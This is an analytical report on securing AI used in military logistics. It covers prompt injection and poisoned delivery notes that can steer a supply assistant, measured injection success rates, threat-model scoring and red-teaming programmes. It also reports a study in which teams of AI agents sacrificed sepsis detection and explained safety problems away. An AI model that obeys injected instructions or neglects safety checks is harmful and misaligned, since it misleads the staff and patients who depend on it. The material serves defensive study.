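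These controls are less effective against a supplier, because the customer's staff may approve a new model without being able to tell what is in it. The customer can still decide when to install an update, and can test it on its own records first.

### What the controls cost in a war

Delay is the main drawback of requiring approval for record changes in wartime. In a hypothetical case, a depot's records show 40 pallets of ammunition, and a missile destroys 30. A sergeant submits a correction to ten, but the approver is at another base and jamming has cut the link for 12 hours. During that time, planners still see 40 pallets and send units to collect ammunition that no longer exists, which is the same damage a hostile edit would cause.

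An office can avoid some of this by applying the sergeant's correction immediately but keeping it out of the training data until somebody reviews it. A model that the office retrains monthly loses little if a record arrives a week late. The review protects the next version of the model, but not the planners who rely on today's number, so a false correction could still misdirect a convoy.

The direction of a change can help decide whether it should wait for a second person's confirmation. One mechanic could be free to report a part as faulty at once, while a second person would have to confirm that a suspect part is healthy, because missing a real fault is usually more dangerous than reporting a false one. In a week when every aircraft must fly, however, a saboteur could ground aircraft by reporting false faults, and the unit would have to wait for a second person to clear them. Casualties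 and transfers could also leave nobody qualified to clear them.

Commanders will therefore want an emergency override, and a hostile insider who has waited for the war would want one too. The override should expire after a few days and leave a local log that staff can send to headquarters once the link returns. Units could use it during peacetime exercises and count how often they need it. If a unit overrides the rule 30 times in a quiet week, its staff have probably stopped treating the second approval as a real check.

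## What changes when language models and software agents do logistics work?

A language model can mistakenly treat text it processes as an instruction, so anyone who can supply that text may be able to direct it. False sensor readings can make a forecasting model's predictions wrong, but they can't give it a new task. Armed forces now use language models in supply and repair work. Some run inside agents, which choose steps towards a goal and use tools such as a search engine, email or an ordering system.

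### Three American examples

*'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that nearly 200 AI agents were already running autonomously at the agency in September 2026. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes simpler bots at the agency that notify suppliers, retrieve proofs of delivery and route referrals. Staff in the agency's weapons-support branch build these bots and test each one under good and bad conditions before using it. The bots follow fixed rules, so an odd sentence in a delivery record cannot redirect them, though it might redirect an agent built on a language model. It is unclear how many of the nearly 200 agents are rule-based bots and how many are built on language models.

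The Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, said in February that AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy and should help people decide rather than decide for them (Mahoney (2026), in *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*). The agency is moving all its data into one cloud system, which will soon give its software more data to work with. The general in charge also hopes to add data from the military services and industry, and to have software agents in the background flag items for staff (Goulait (2026), in *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*).

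When the war with Iran began in February 2026, US Transportation Command seated data specialists beside its operators, and they produced about 33 applications in the first two weeks, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. The specialists had 24 hours to deliver a first working version, which they then improved using operators' feedback. One tool reads incoming State Department cables and summarises the ones that affect the command, such as those about overflight restrictions. The command later gave the tool access to Maven's data on aircraft movements and cargo flows. It can now summarise for the commander, in about 15 seconds, what moved in the past day and what was late, a task that used to occupy four or five people for hours. Operators' feedback shows whether a cable summary is useful, but would probably not reveal that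 it had left out an important cable.

The Army is piloting a maintenance assistant that soldiers open on a phone, tablet or laptop. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* that it searches 200 to 250 technical manuals for passages relevant to a repair. Soldiers can also use it to record equipment faults, which their supervisors then vet. Supply clerks can see stock levels and use the collected maintenance requests to order parts through the Army's existing logistics system. The Army wants to add repair forecasts later. Roberts has warned that adversaries could disable AI tools by attacking the connections they depend on, so units that adopt the assistant would be wise to keep some paper manuals.

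### How instructions and data get mixed

A language model that looks up documents works in four steps:

1. Software cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and fetches the closest passages, often about five.
3. The software joins the developer's instructions, the passages and the question into a single text.
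4. The model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting what comes next in that text.

The third step creates the security problem. Well-designed database software keeps commands separate from data, so it treats a part named "delete all records" as data and doesn't run the name as a command. A language model receives both in one stream. Developers can mark where a document begins and train the model to give priority to their own instructions, but the model still sometimes follows instructions in the document instead.

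An attacker can exploit the lookup in two ways. Prompt injection puts an instruction for the model into a document. A poisoned reference document contains a false statement, which the model repeats as fact. Poisoned training data takes effect only after the next training run, whereas a poisoned reference document can take effect as soon as it enters the library. This kind of poisoning is also easier to undo, because deleting the document stops it from affecting later answers.

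### A delivery note that stops an order

In an invented example, a depot has 40 hydraulic pumps, uses ten a week and waits four weeks for a delivery, so it needs to order more today. A language-model assistant reads the stock records and the suppliers' delivery notes, and recommends what to buy. Someone who has broken into a supplier's email adds a line to one delivery note.

The line might falsely state that 40 more pumps will arrive on Friday. The assistant then counts 80 pumps and recommends waiting. This is a poisoned reference document, and it would probably fool a human clerk too.

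The line might instead be a prompt injection, an instruction telling any software that reads the note to treat pumps as fully stocked. A clerk would find the line bizarre, and an ordinary program that reads only the quantity box would not process it, but the assistant might follow the instruction.

Both attacks produce the same recommendation, and each week that either goes unnoticed will leave the depot without pumps for a week. But they need different defences. The depot can catch the false delivery by asking the carrier whether it has the pumps. It can block the injected instruction by using an ordinary program to copy the item number and quantity from each note and pass only those to the assistant, but the assistant would then also miss useful remarks, such as a warning that the new pumps need a different seal.

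### How often the attacks work

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) measured both attacks on a system that watches for intruders on computer networks. The system describes each network connection in words and looks up similar ones in a library of 2,000 labelled examples. A small language model then classifies the connection as harmless or as one of nine types of attack.

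In the injection test, the researchers added an instruction to one retrieved document. When the model received only that document, the instruction changed its answer in 35% to 55% of cases, depending on the wording. When the model also received four clean documents, the rate fell to between 0.6% and 2.4%. A stock assistant could face either situation, because a question about a common fault might bring up five manual pages, while a question about one delivery may depend on a single note.

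The poisoning test used copied descriptions of real attacks, labelled harmless and added to the library. The defence moves suspicious documents down the search results, mainly those whose content does not match their label. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Poisoned documents, relative to library size | Score without defence | Score with defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
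| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

At poisoning levels of 5% and above, the defended system did no better than the undefended one. The abstract reports that the defended system kept 57% of its clean performance at the highest level of poisoning, but the undefended system kept 62%. The defence also made performance worse under some injections. When the model saw five documents, an instruction that claimed an administrator's authority lowered the score from 0.270 to 0.240. Switching on the defence lowered it further, to 0.161, because the defence also reshuffled the clean documents.

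Adding one or two poisoned documents had no effect, but they weren't written to target a particular question. Apurba and colleagues cite other research in which an attack using purpose-made documents succeeded more than 90% of the time against commercial systems.

These percentages are a poor guide to military logistics. The system was weak even on clean data, and a conventional method based on decision trees scored 0.678 on the same test. The language model was small and old, and newer ones may resist injected instructions better. The benefit of using several independent documents is more likely to apply to military logistics, as long as the attacker did not write most of them.

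### An insider whom outsiders can instruct

An agent that orders parts through a clerk's account has the clerk's permissions, but it may also take instructions from anyone whose text it reads. A supplier's salesman can't order anything himself because he has no account on the depot's system, but if the agent reads his emails, he can try to get it to place orders for him. Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority.

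Nobody can bribe a software agent, and it has no grievances, but it is worse than most employees at recognising a strange request. A clerk who found an order addressed to them in a delivery note would probably show it to a colleague, while an agent might follow it. An attack that works on one agent will probably also work on every copy at other depots, whereas a spy has to recruit clerks one at a time.

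Attackers may also find it easier to practise on an agent than on a military forecasting model. Someone attacking an agent built on a commercial language model could buy access to the same model, though they would still have to guess the agent's instructions and permissions.

Each agent should have its own account, so that the log does not record its actions as a clerk's and the security team can shut it down without locking out a person.

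Contracts with suppliers help only a little. According to GovCIO Media's *DLA CIO*, Roberts calls them the Defense Logistics Agency's first line of defence against risks from other companies, because they let the agency hold its main contractors responsible for their subcontractors' cybersecurity. This should make it harder to break into a supplier's email, but it doesn't stop a dishonest supplier from writing whatever it likes in a delivery note.

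### Agents that leave the checking to others

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a second agent at a depot would catch the first one's mistakes. It compares single agents with teams of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so a program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients. Since 28 had sepsis, it would miss at least half of them, and the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

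Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for the next two most capable models and no more than about five for the two least capable. The gap did not always grow with capability, since Mythos Preview had the smallest one on another task.

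Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work, so they were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they did see a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or explain it away. Neither reviewing each other's work nor sharing a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file.

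Nobody attacked these teams, and they worked on software and consulting tasks, so the study does not measure how well agents catch manipulation. The same habit could still be dangerous in a supply office. Suppose one agent reads delivery notes, a second calculates orders and a third places them. The second agent receives the figure of 80 pumps but not the delivery note, so it could not find the false line in the note even if it checked. A safety lead would need to see the original documents, but that would expose it to injected instructions too, and if it could change everything, it would be the best agent to hijack. Letting the lead stop an order but not alter it would be safer.

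### Telling an error from an attack

Language models also make mistakes when nobody interferes with them. An early version of the Army's maintenance assistant often hallucinated, fluently stating invented facts. The developers reduced this by having it take passages directly from the manuals. Where such errors are common, a clerk who sees a wrong recommendation will reasonably blame the software and correct the number without checking who wrote the delivery note.

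Checking a language model's output is tiring even without an adversary. In 2024 the Pentagon's outgoing AI chief told Congress that "it takes a very high cognitive load" to validate that output (Washington Technology, *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks*, 2024). Models have improved a great deal since then, which makes each remaining error more suspicious but also gives staff less reason to look for errors.

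An office can investigate a suspicious answer by asking the model the same question again, first with the same documents and then with each one removed in turn. A number the model invented will often change between runs, while a number from a document will usually return until the office removes that document. With five documents this takes only six runs, but the office must have kept a record of what the model read. The test identifies the document responsible but not whether the error was deliberate, since a supplier's typing mistake would give the same result.

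### Permissions, approval and sources

Narrow permissions limit the damage even when an injection succeeds. An agent that reads suppliers' notes could be allowed to draft orders but not place them, and one that places orders could be given only checked numbers. The Defense Logistics Agency is connecting a virtual assistant to a portal where customers can check and cancel orders, according to its *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026). Such an assistant should be able to cancel only the requesting customer's orders.

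In the pump example, narrow permissions would not help, because the harm comes from an order that nobody places. Human approval would not help either if the clerk sees only proposed orders. The depot could catch missing orders with ordinary software that applies a fixed rule, such as reordering when stock falls to four weeks' supply, and sends the clerk every case where the assistant's decision differs from the rule.

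Showing the source of each answer works well against hallucination, since a mechanic can compare a bolt setting with the manual page it came from. It works less well against a poisoned document, because the clerk who checks the source will find the false delivery confirmed there. The screen should therefore show who wrote the document and when. Transportation Command is building a "secure, authoritative data layer", according to DefenseScoop, which might help if it keeps those details. The clerk also needs to see all the text the model is given. In the network experiment, one of the injected instructions was in a comment that a web page would not display, and it changed 35% of answers when the model was given only that document.

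Approval also takes staff time. Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department official, said at an event in October 2026 that budget cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He would let agents work alone only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and well-protected networks. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping humans involved. Both work for civilian agencies, but a military supply office could face the same staff shortage.

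War makes the shortage worse. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that people cannot easily verify a system's recommendations under time pressure and tend to trust them too much, and that the software has already narrowed the options before anyone decides. Their memo is a policy argument about choosing targets and does not measure how often approval fails. Many supply decisions allow more time, and a pump order can usually wait an hour. A commander's wartime morning summary is closer to the cases they describe. In April, Transportation Command's leader praised "smart" systems for speeding up options and decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026). Fully checking each summary by hand would lose much of that speed.

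Spot checks take less time than checking every statement, but they can miss a false one. Suppose each daily summary contains 100 statements, one of them a falsehood planted by an adversary, and an officer checks ten at random. The officer has a 10% chance of finding the false statement each day and an 88% chance of finding at least one over 20 days (1 − 0.9^20). An adversary who needs to deceive the commander only once would still succeed 90% of the time. The officer would do better to check the few statements that would change that day's plan, such as a report that a country has closed its airspace.

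## How is a threat model for one readiness system built?

To build a threat model for a readiness system, a defender picks a decision that depends on the system's machine learning model, traces the data behind it, and works out who could make the decision go wrong and how much harm that would do.

As an invented example, suppose a transport squadron has 12 aircraft and flies about 20 sorties a day (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). Every Monday its supply officer orders spare parts for the next 30 days, and a model recommends how many of each to order. If the model recommends too few fuel pumps, an aircraft will eventually be grounded until one arrives. The defender can therefore measure harm in lost sorties, which a commander will understand.

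The order depends on five flows of data:

1. Mechanics record the parts they use, and storekeepers record what is on the shelves.
2. Aircraft upload sensor readings after each flight.
3. A contractor retrains the model on these records every three months and sends the squadron a new version.
4. The model reads the latest records and sensor readings and produces a forecast.
5. The supply officer checks the forecast and sends an order to a depot.

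An enemy who only reads the forecast does not directly reduce the number of sorties the squadron flies. A score based on sorties therefore leaves out spying, and the defender should list it separately.

### Starting from ways to subvert the system

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed a method for finding attack paths in nuclear reactors that will run with few or no people on site. *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations* (Spirito, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to several reactor systems, including a network of sensors for a small reactor on a military base.

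The team first lists everything an attacker could target. For a fictional reactor-control system, the list includes the sensor database, the algorithms, the software used to write them, the company that supplies them, that company's experts and its quarterly updates. For each target, the team asks how someone could subvert it, what abilities the attacker would need, which controls would stop or reveal the attack, and whether the attacker could get round them. The team usually finds new targets this way, so it repeats the cycle until it understands the system well enough.

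In one example, the attacker wants to stop a nuclear plant from producing power. They could distort the data about the reactor's control rods so that the automatic system shuts the reactor down unnecessarily. To do that, they would need to find a weakness, turn it into a plan, get the necessary tools, break into the network and control the rod data. A defender can give an attack path lower priority if no likely attacker can manage all five steps.

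In STRIDE, a team works through a diagram element by element, whereas the Idaho method starts from what an attacker wants to happen. The Idaho method is also more likely to include a supplier's staff, who may not appear on a diagram of the customer's data. Its main weakness is that it doesn't produce numbers, so a team can end up with a long list and no clear way to rank it.

A year later, the laboratory gave six attack scenarios to teams at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) reports that both teams subverted a machine-learning system. The teams used simulators and test equipment, so the results are evidence that such attacks are possible, but not that anyone is likely to try them on a working reactor.

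For the squadron, the outcome to work back from is that the officer orders too few parts. Four paths lead there:

- Shaded entries: rushed mechanics take parts without recording them, so recorded demand is too low and recorded stock too high.
- Stolen account: an intruder logs in as a storekeeper and raises the recorded stock of a few critical parts.
- Tampered update: someone at the contractor, or an intruder on its network, alters the model before delivery.
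- Crafted sensor change: a skilled attacker makes small computed changes to sensor readings so that worn pumps look healthy.

### Scoring the four paths

The defender can estimate the average number of sorties lost to each path per year by multiplying four numbers: the chance that someone tries the path in a given year, the chance that the attempt gets past the controls, the sorties lost each day while the attack works, and the days until somebody notices it.

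| Path | Yearly chance | Chance of passing controls | Sorties lost a day | Days unnoticed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaded entries | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 180 | 18 |
| Stolen account | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 3 |
| Tampered update | 0.02 | 0.5 | 5 | 60 | 3 |
| Crafted sensor change | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 0.02 |

Shaded entries rank first, although nobody intends harm, because they are certain to happen and can last half a year. The crafted sensor change, which resembles the attacks in much of the academic research, ranks last by a wide margin. Even if the defender's estimate were a hundred times too low, its score would be only 2.

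The stolen account and the tampered update have the same score, but the first is a 5% chance of losing 60 sorties and the second is a 1% chance of losing 300. A commander who could absorb the loss of 60 sorties but not 300 should worry more about the update.

If a storekeeper counts the critical parts every week, the count exposes any gap between the shelves and the records, so unrecorded removals and false stock figures last no more than seven days. The scores for shaded entries and the stolen account each fall to 0.7. The count doesn't detect the tampered update, because the records match the shelves and the error is in the model. That path still scores 3 and now ranks first.

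The squadron should therefore aim its next control at the model. The supply officer could compare each forecast with average use over the past year and question any large difference. If this check exposed a tampered update in ten days instead of 60, the update's score would fall to 0.5. Second approvals and logs, which help against insiders, would instead reduce the chance of passing the controls.

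Statistical checks on the records take little effort but are easy to overrate. *Robust and Resilient Logistics Operations in a Degraded Information Environment* (Snyder, Bodine-Baron and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study for the US Air Force, tested one that fraud investigators use. It relies on Benford's Law, a pattern in many kinds of data in which about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. People who invent numbers tend to break the pattern. Air Force parts prices followed it, but demand for repairable aircraft parts did not. In simulated data that followed it, the check detected false entries only when they made up at least about 9% of the total. An intruder could alter 800 of 10,000 records without this check detecting it, and one targeting the squadron would need to alter only a few.

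### Taking success rates from published attacks

The squadron's numbers are guesses. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, try to replace some of the guesswork with results from published experiments. Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about it with one type of attacker in mind, such as an employee or a customer. FRAME converts most of the answers to numbers between 0 and 1, then scores a fixed list of attacks in four steps:

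1. Feasibility: each attack requires certain conditions, such as the ability to change training data. FRAME multiplies the scores for those conditions, puts the result on a logarithmic scale and rescales it to between 0 and 1. It does this separately for digital and physical versions of the attack.
2. Success rate: FRAME looks up how often similar attacks worked in published experiments. If it finds no exact match, it uses less similar experiments and gives them less weight.
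3. Likelihood: it multiplies feasibility by success rate for each version, then calculates the chance that at least one version works.
4. Risk: it multiplies the likelihood by the impact and by ten, which gives a score from 0 to 10.

In a hypothetical case, the digital version of an attack has a likelihood of 0.3 and the physical version 0.1. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9), or 0.37. With an impact of 0.9, the risk score is 3.3.

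The printed formula for impact contradicts its description. It subtracts the severity of each harm from one and multiplies the results, so severities of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Worse harms therefore produce a lower score, although Shapira and colleagues write that the score should rise with severity. They probably meant to subtract the product from one, which gives 0.9.

They tried FRAME on six real systems, including a malware filter for email and a model that ranks product reviews for an online shop. The highest risk for the shop, with a score of 5.98, was a fake buyer who keeps submitting reviews and watches which ones rise up the page. Retraining the model to resist such attacks cut the score to 1.80, which left an attack that slows the system down as the highest risk. As in the squadron, the order changed because a control that works on one path leaves the others unchanged.

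However, FRAME probably overstates the benefit of retraining. It multiplies the old score, which already includes the attack's old success rate, by the new success rate. If retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 30%, the risk should halve, but FRAME reduces it by 70%.

Three specialists rated FRAME's accuracy at nine out of ten on average. This is weak support, because they saw its rankings before rating them, and the evaluation didn't include attacks on the six systems. None of those systems forecasts failures or demand. More than half of the publications in FRAME's database concern computer vision, so it would probably have to rely on loosely related experiments for a parts forecast. It also doesn't cover mistakes by honest mechanics in a hurry, and it has no separate term for the time an attack goes unnoticed, which the weekly count shortens. The squadron could use FRAME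 to check its list of attacks on the model, and keep its own scores for everything else.

### An adversary who picks the week

In a war, an enemy is much more likely to use a stolen account, and each missing part causes more lost sorties. If the yearly chance rises to 0.8 and the loss to ten sorties a day, then even with the weekly count the score becomes 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 × 7 = 28, which is 40 times its peacetime level.

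The squadron should keep separate scores for peace and war, because averaging them would hide how much the stolen account's score rises in war. If the squadron sees a 5% chance of war next year, the combined score for the stolen account is (0.95 × 0.7) + (0.05 × 28), or about 2.1. That is below the tampered update's peacetime score of 3, so a defender who ranked paths by their averages would put the stolen account second and might not prepare for it.

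Even a separate wartime score rests on the assumption that the timing of an attack is unrelated to the harm it does. This is roughly true of equipment failures, but an enemy can wait until an attack would do the most harm. Suppose that false stock figures make the squadron lose two sorties a day in 50 ordinary weeks of the year, and ten a day in the two weeks of a major airlift. The squadron would lose about 16 sorties on average if the attack came in a random week, but 70 if the enemy waited for a week of the airlift.

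An enemy can also break in during peacetime and change nothing until the airlift, so the weekly count would not reveal the break-in before then. The estimated 2% chance of a tampered update assumes the enemy has easier options, and it may rise once the squadron closes them, because the enemy can switch paths.

War also makes false records harder to spot. Snyder and colleagues give the example of spare parts for the F-22 fighter arriving at a base with no F-22s. In peacetime somebody would ask why, but during a deployment the staff might assume the aircraft were on their way and nobody had told them. The squadron's staff may also be too busy for the weekly count. If they skip it and the false figures last for 30 days, the wartime score rises from 28 to 120.

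The estimates are uncertain. If each of the four numbers is off by a factor of three, the score could be off by a factor of 81. Estimates of the yearly chance also go out of date quickly, given how fast AI models improved in the British break-in tests described earlier.

Snyder and colleagues rank data systems by how well protected their networks are, from the military's classified network down to systems on the open internet shared with companies. They then compare that ranking with how soon false data would affect flying and how long recovery would take. This is cruder than a score, but it doesn't require estimating the chance of an attack or guessing what an enemy intends.

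### What the Pentagon requires

The main official guidance is the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). It advises teams on which of the department's existing security controls matter most for AI, and leaves each organisation to choose the ones that suit its system. It relies heavily on ATLAS for its list of threats. Officials must still assess and authorise every system.

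Under the guide, the squadron's team would judge how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, select controls to match, and record any departures from the standard set of controls for the official who authorises the system. The guide does not apply retroactively to existing systems, but organisations are supposed to use it in annual security reviews and, where feasible, when they upgrade a system.

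The guide leaves expectations about a model's performance to other documents, so the squadron could follow all the guide's security advice and still not know how often its forecasts are normally wrong. It needs to know this to recognise a corrupted model. In September 2025 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2025), announced a new approach to cybersecurity risk that includes continuous monitoring. Monitoring a network for intruders would help with the stolen account, but would not by itself reveal that a delivered model underestimates the need for fuel pumps.

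Testing rules are strictest for weapons. A January 2023 Pentagon directive directs the department's chief tester to evaluate whether the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under the tester's oversight have met testing standards in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. A parts forecast is not a weapon, so this rule would not cover it.

### Testing for attacks

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined how the Air Force should test AI. Its *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) concluded that the most likely attacks on AI begin with ordinary access to a computer system, and that familiar threats such as insiders and software flaws often outweigh new ones. The squadron's scores follow the same pattern.

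The committee also concluded that nobody can test a model for every possible backdoor trigger. It recommended monitoring models in use for drops in performance, and suggested that testers make a model fail with a simulated backdoor to check whether the monitoring detects it. The squadron could do this with little effort. Testers could make a copy of the system, install a model altered to halve its forecast for fuel pumps in a chosen month, and count the days until the comparison with past use exposes it. The squadron could then replace its guess of ten days with the measured number.

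The National Academies also called for red-teaming, in which friendly testers act as the enemy. The Pentagon still has little capacity to do this for AI in the field. According to the programme page for *SABER*, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, and the risks to AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". SABER is meant to build a red team that can serve as a model, and to test it on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years.

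DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the red team will get different amounts of information about the systems it attacks, to measure how much difference this makes. This could improve on the RAND and handwriting experiments described earlier, which varied an attacker's knowledge only in the laboratory. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the plan was four months of preparation, then nine months with four exercises.

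No results from SABER appear to be public, and companies were still joining in 2026. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. Any results will concern vehicles, so the squadron could apply them only loosely to a parts forecast.

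### The dispute over waiving tests

While DARPA was working out how to attack military AI, the Pentagon was making it easier to skip tests. Its January 2026 AI strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law. The strategy also requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum of 5 June supported the same pace. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes these changes and criticises how the department has handled them.

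Advocates of speed argue that military advantage depends on how widely a force uses a technology, and that slow procurement rules keep useful tools from the people who need them. Kane and Chaudhry accept much of this and think many barriers should have been removed long ago. They also point out that testing a system once and then using it indefinitely does not suit models that change constantly.

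They object that the department has not expanded its ability to evaluate models at the same rate. In May it increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. The June memorandum made reliability one of its four pillars but assigned no office to ensure it and directed no funding to the work. Kane and Chaudhry argue that haste could also defeat its own purpose, because people in the field stop using a model that fails in ways nobody warned them about.

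The squadron's numbers partly support both sides. Suppose each quarterly update would save one more sortie every ten days than the version it replaces. Delaying each update for 30 days of tests would then lose 12 sorties a year, four times the peacetime score for a tampered update, so long tests are hard to justify on this measure. Five-day tests would lose only two sorties a year, so skipping tests would save very little. The calculation leaves out the ordinary faults that a test would catch and the greater harm that a tampered model could do in a war.

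### Working without the forecast

If the squadron stops trusting its forecast, it needs another way to order parts. Snyder and colleagues suggest several precautions for Air Force logistics staff, who would take more of them as the official cyber threat level rises:

- Phone the responsible office before any action that would take a long time to undo, such as destroying parts that a database lists as obsolete.
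- Spot-check records instead of waiting for an error to appear.
- Print stock lists and warehouse locations regularly, or copy them to discs that are not connected to a network.
- Practise manual procedures more often.

These precautions slow work down, so the squadron should reserve the most burdensome ones for functions with little time to spare. Snyder and colleagues measure that spare time as "buffer time". In their example, corrupted data stop the flow of parts to a forward base within one day, but the base has spares for another three weeks, so flying suffers after 22 days. The staff take one day to detect the problem, two to evaluate it and seven to restore supply, or ten days in all. The buffer is the difference, 22 − 10 = 12 days, so the base recovers before it loses a sortie.

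The squadron may have less time than this suggests, because the same forecast could have determined which spares went into its package. If a tampered model had halved the number of fuel pumps in the package, they would run out after ten and a half days instead of 21. Flying would suffer after eleven and a half days, which leaves a buffer of a day and a half. The squadron should set minimum quantities for its most critical parts by hand and not let the model lower them.

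Falling back to ordering by hand too readily also loses sorties. If ordering by hand loses the squadron one sortie a day and an investigation takes ten days, each false alarm loses ten sorties. That is more than twice the total of the four peacetime scores once the weekly count is in place. The officer should first respond to a strange forecast with small checks, such as counting the part and phoning the depot.

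If the count and the call do not explain the forecast, the officer can order from last year's average use, the printed stock list and the hand-set minimums. Investigators should talk to the people whose names appear in the log, because an intruder may have used a real account or altered the log. The officer can then run the model alongside the manual orders for a few weeks and rely on it again once its forecasts match what the mechanics use.

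The squadron should also report the problem beyond its own base. An enemy might slightly corrupt the maintenance, supply and transport records for one type of aircraft, and each office could dismiss the errors it sees as a nuisance. Snyder and colleagues found that no single authority saw all the Air Force's error reports, and proposed a central office that would receive copies and look for coordinated attacks. They also noticed that exercises let units ask other units for help. Those units might have the same problem in a widespread attack, so the squadron should practise at least once without outside help.
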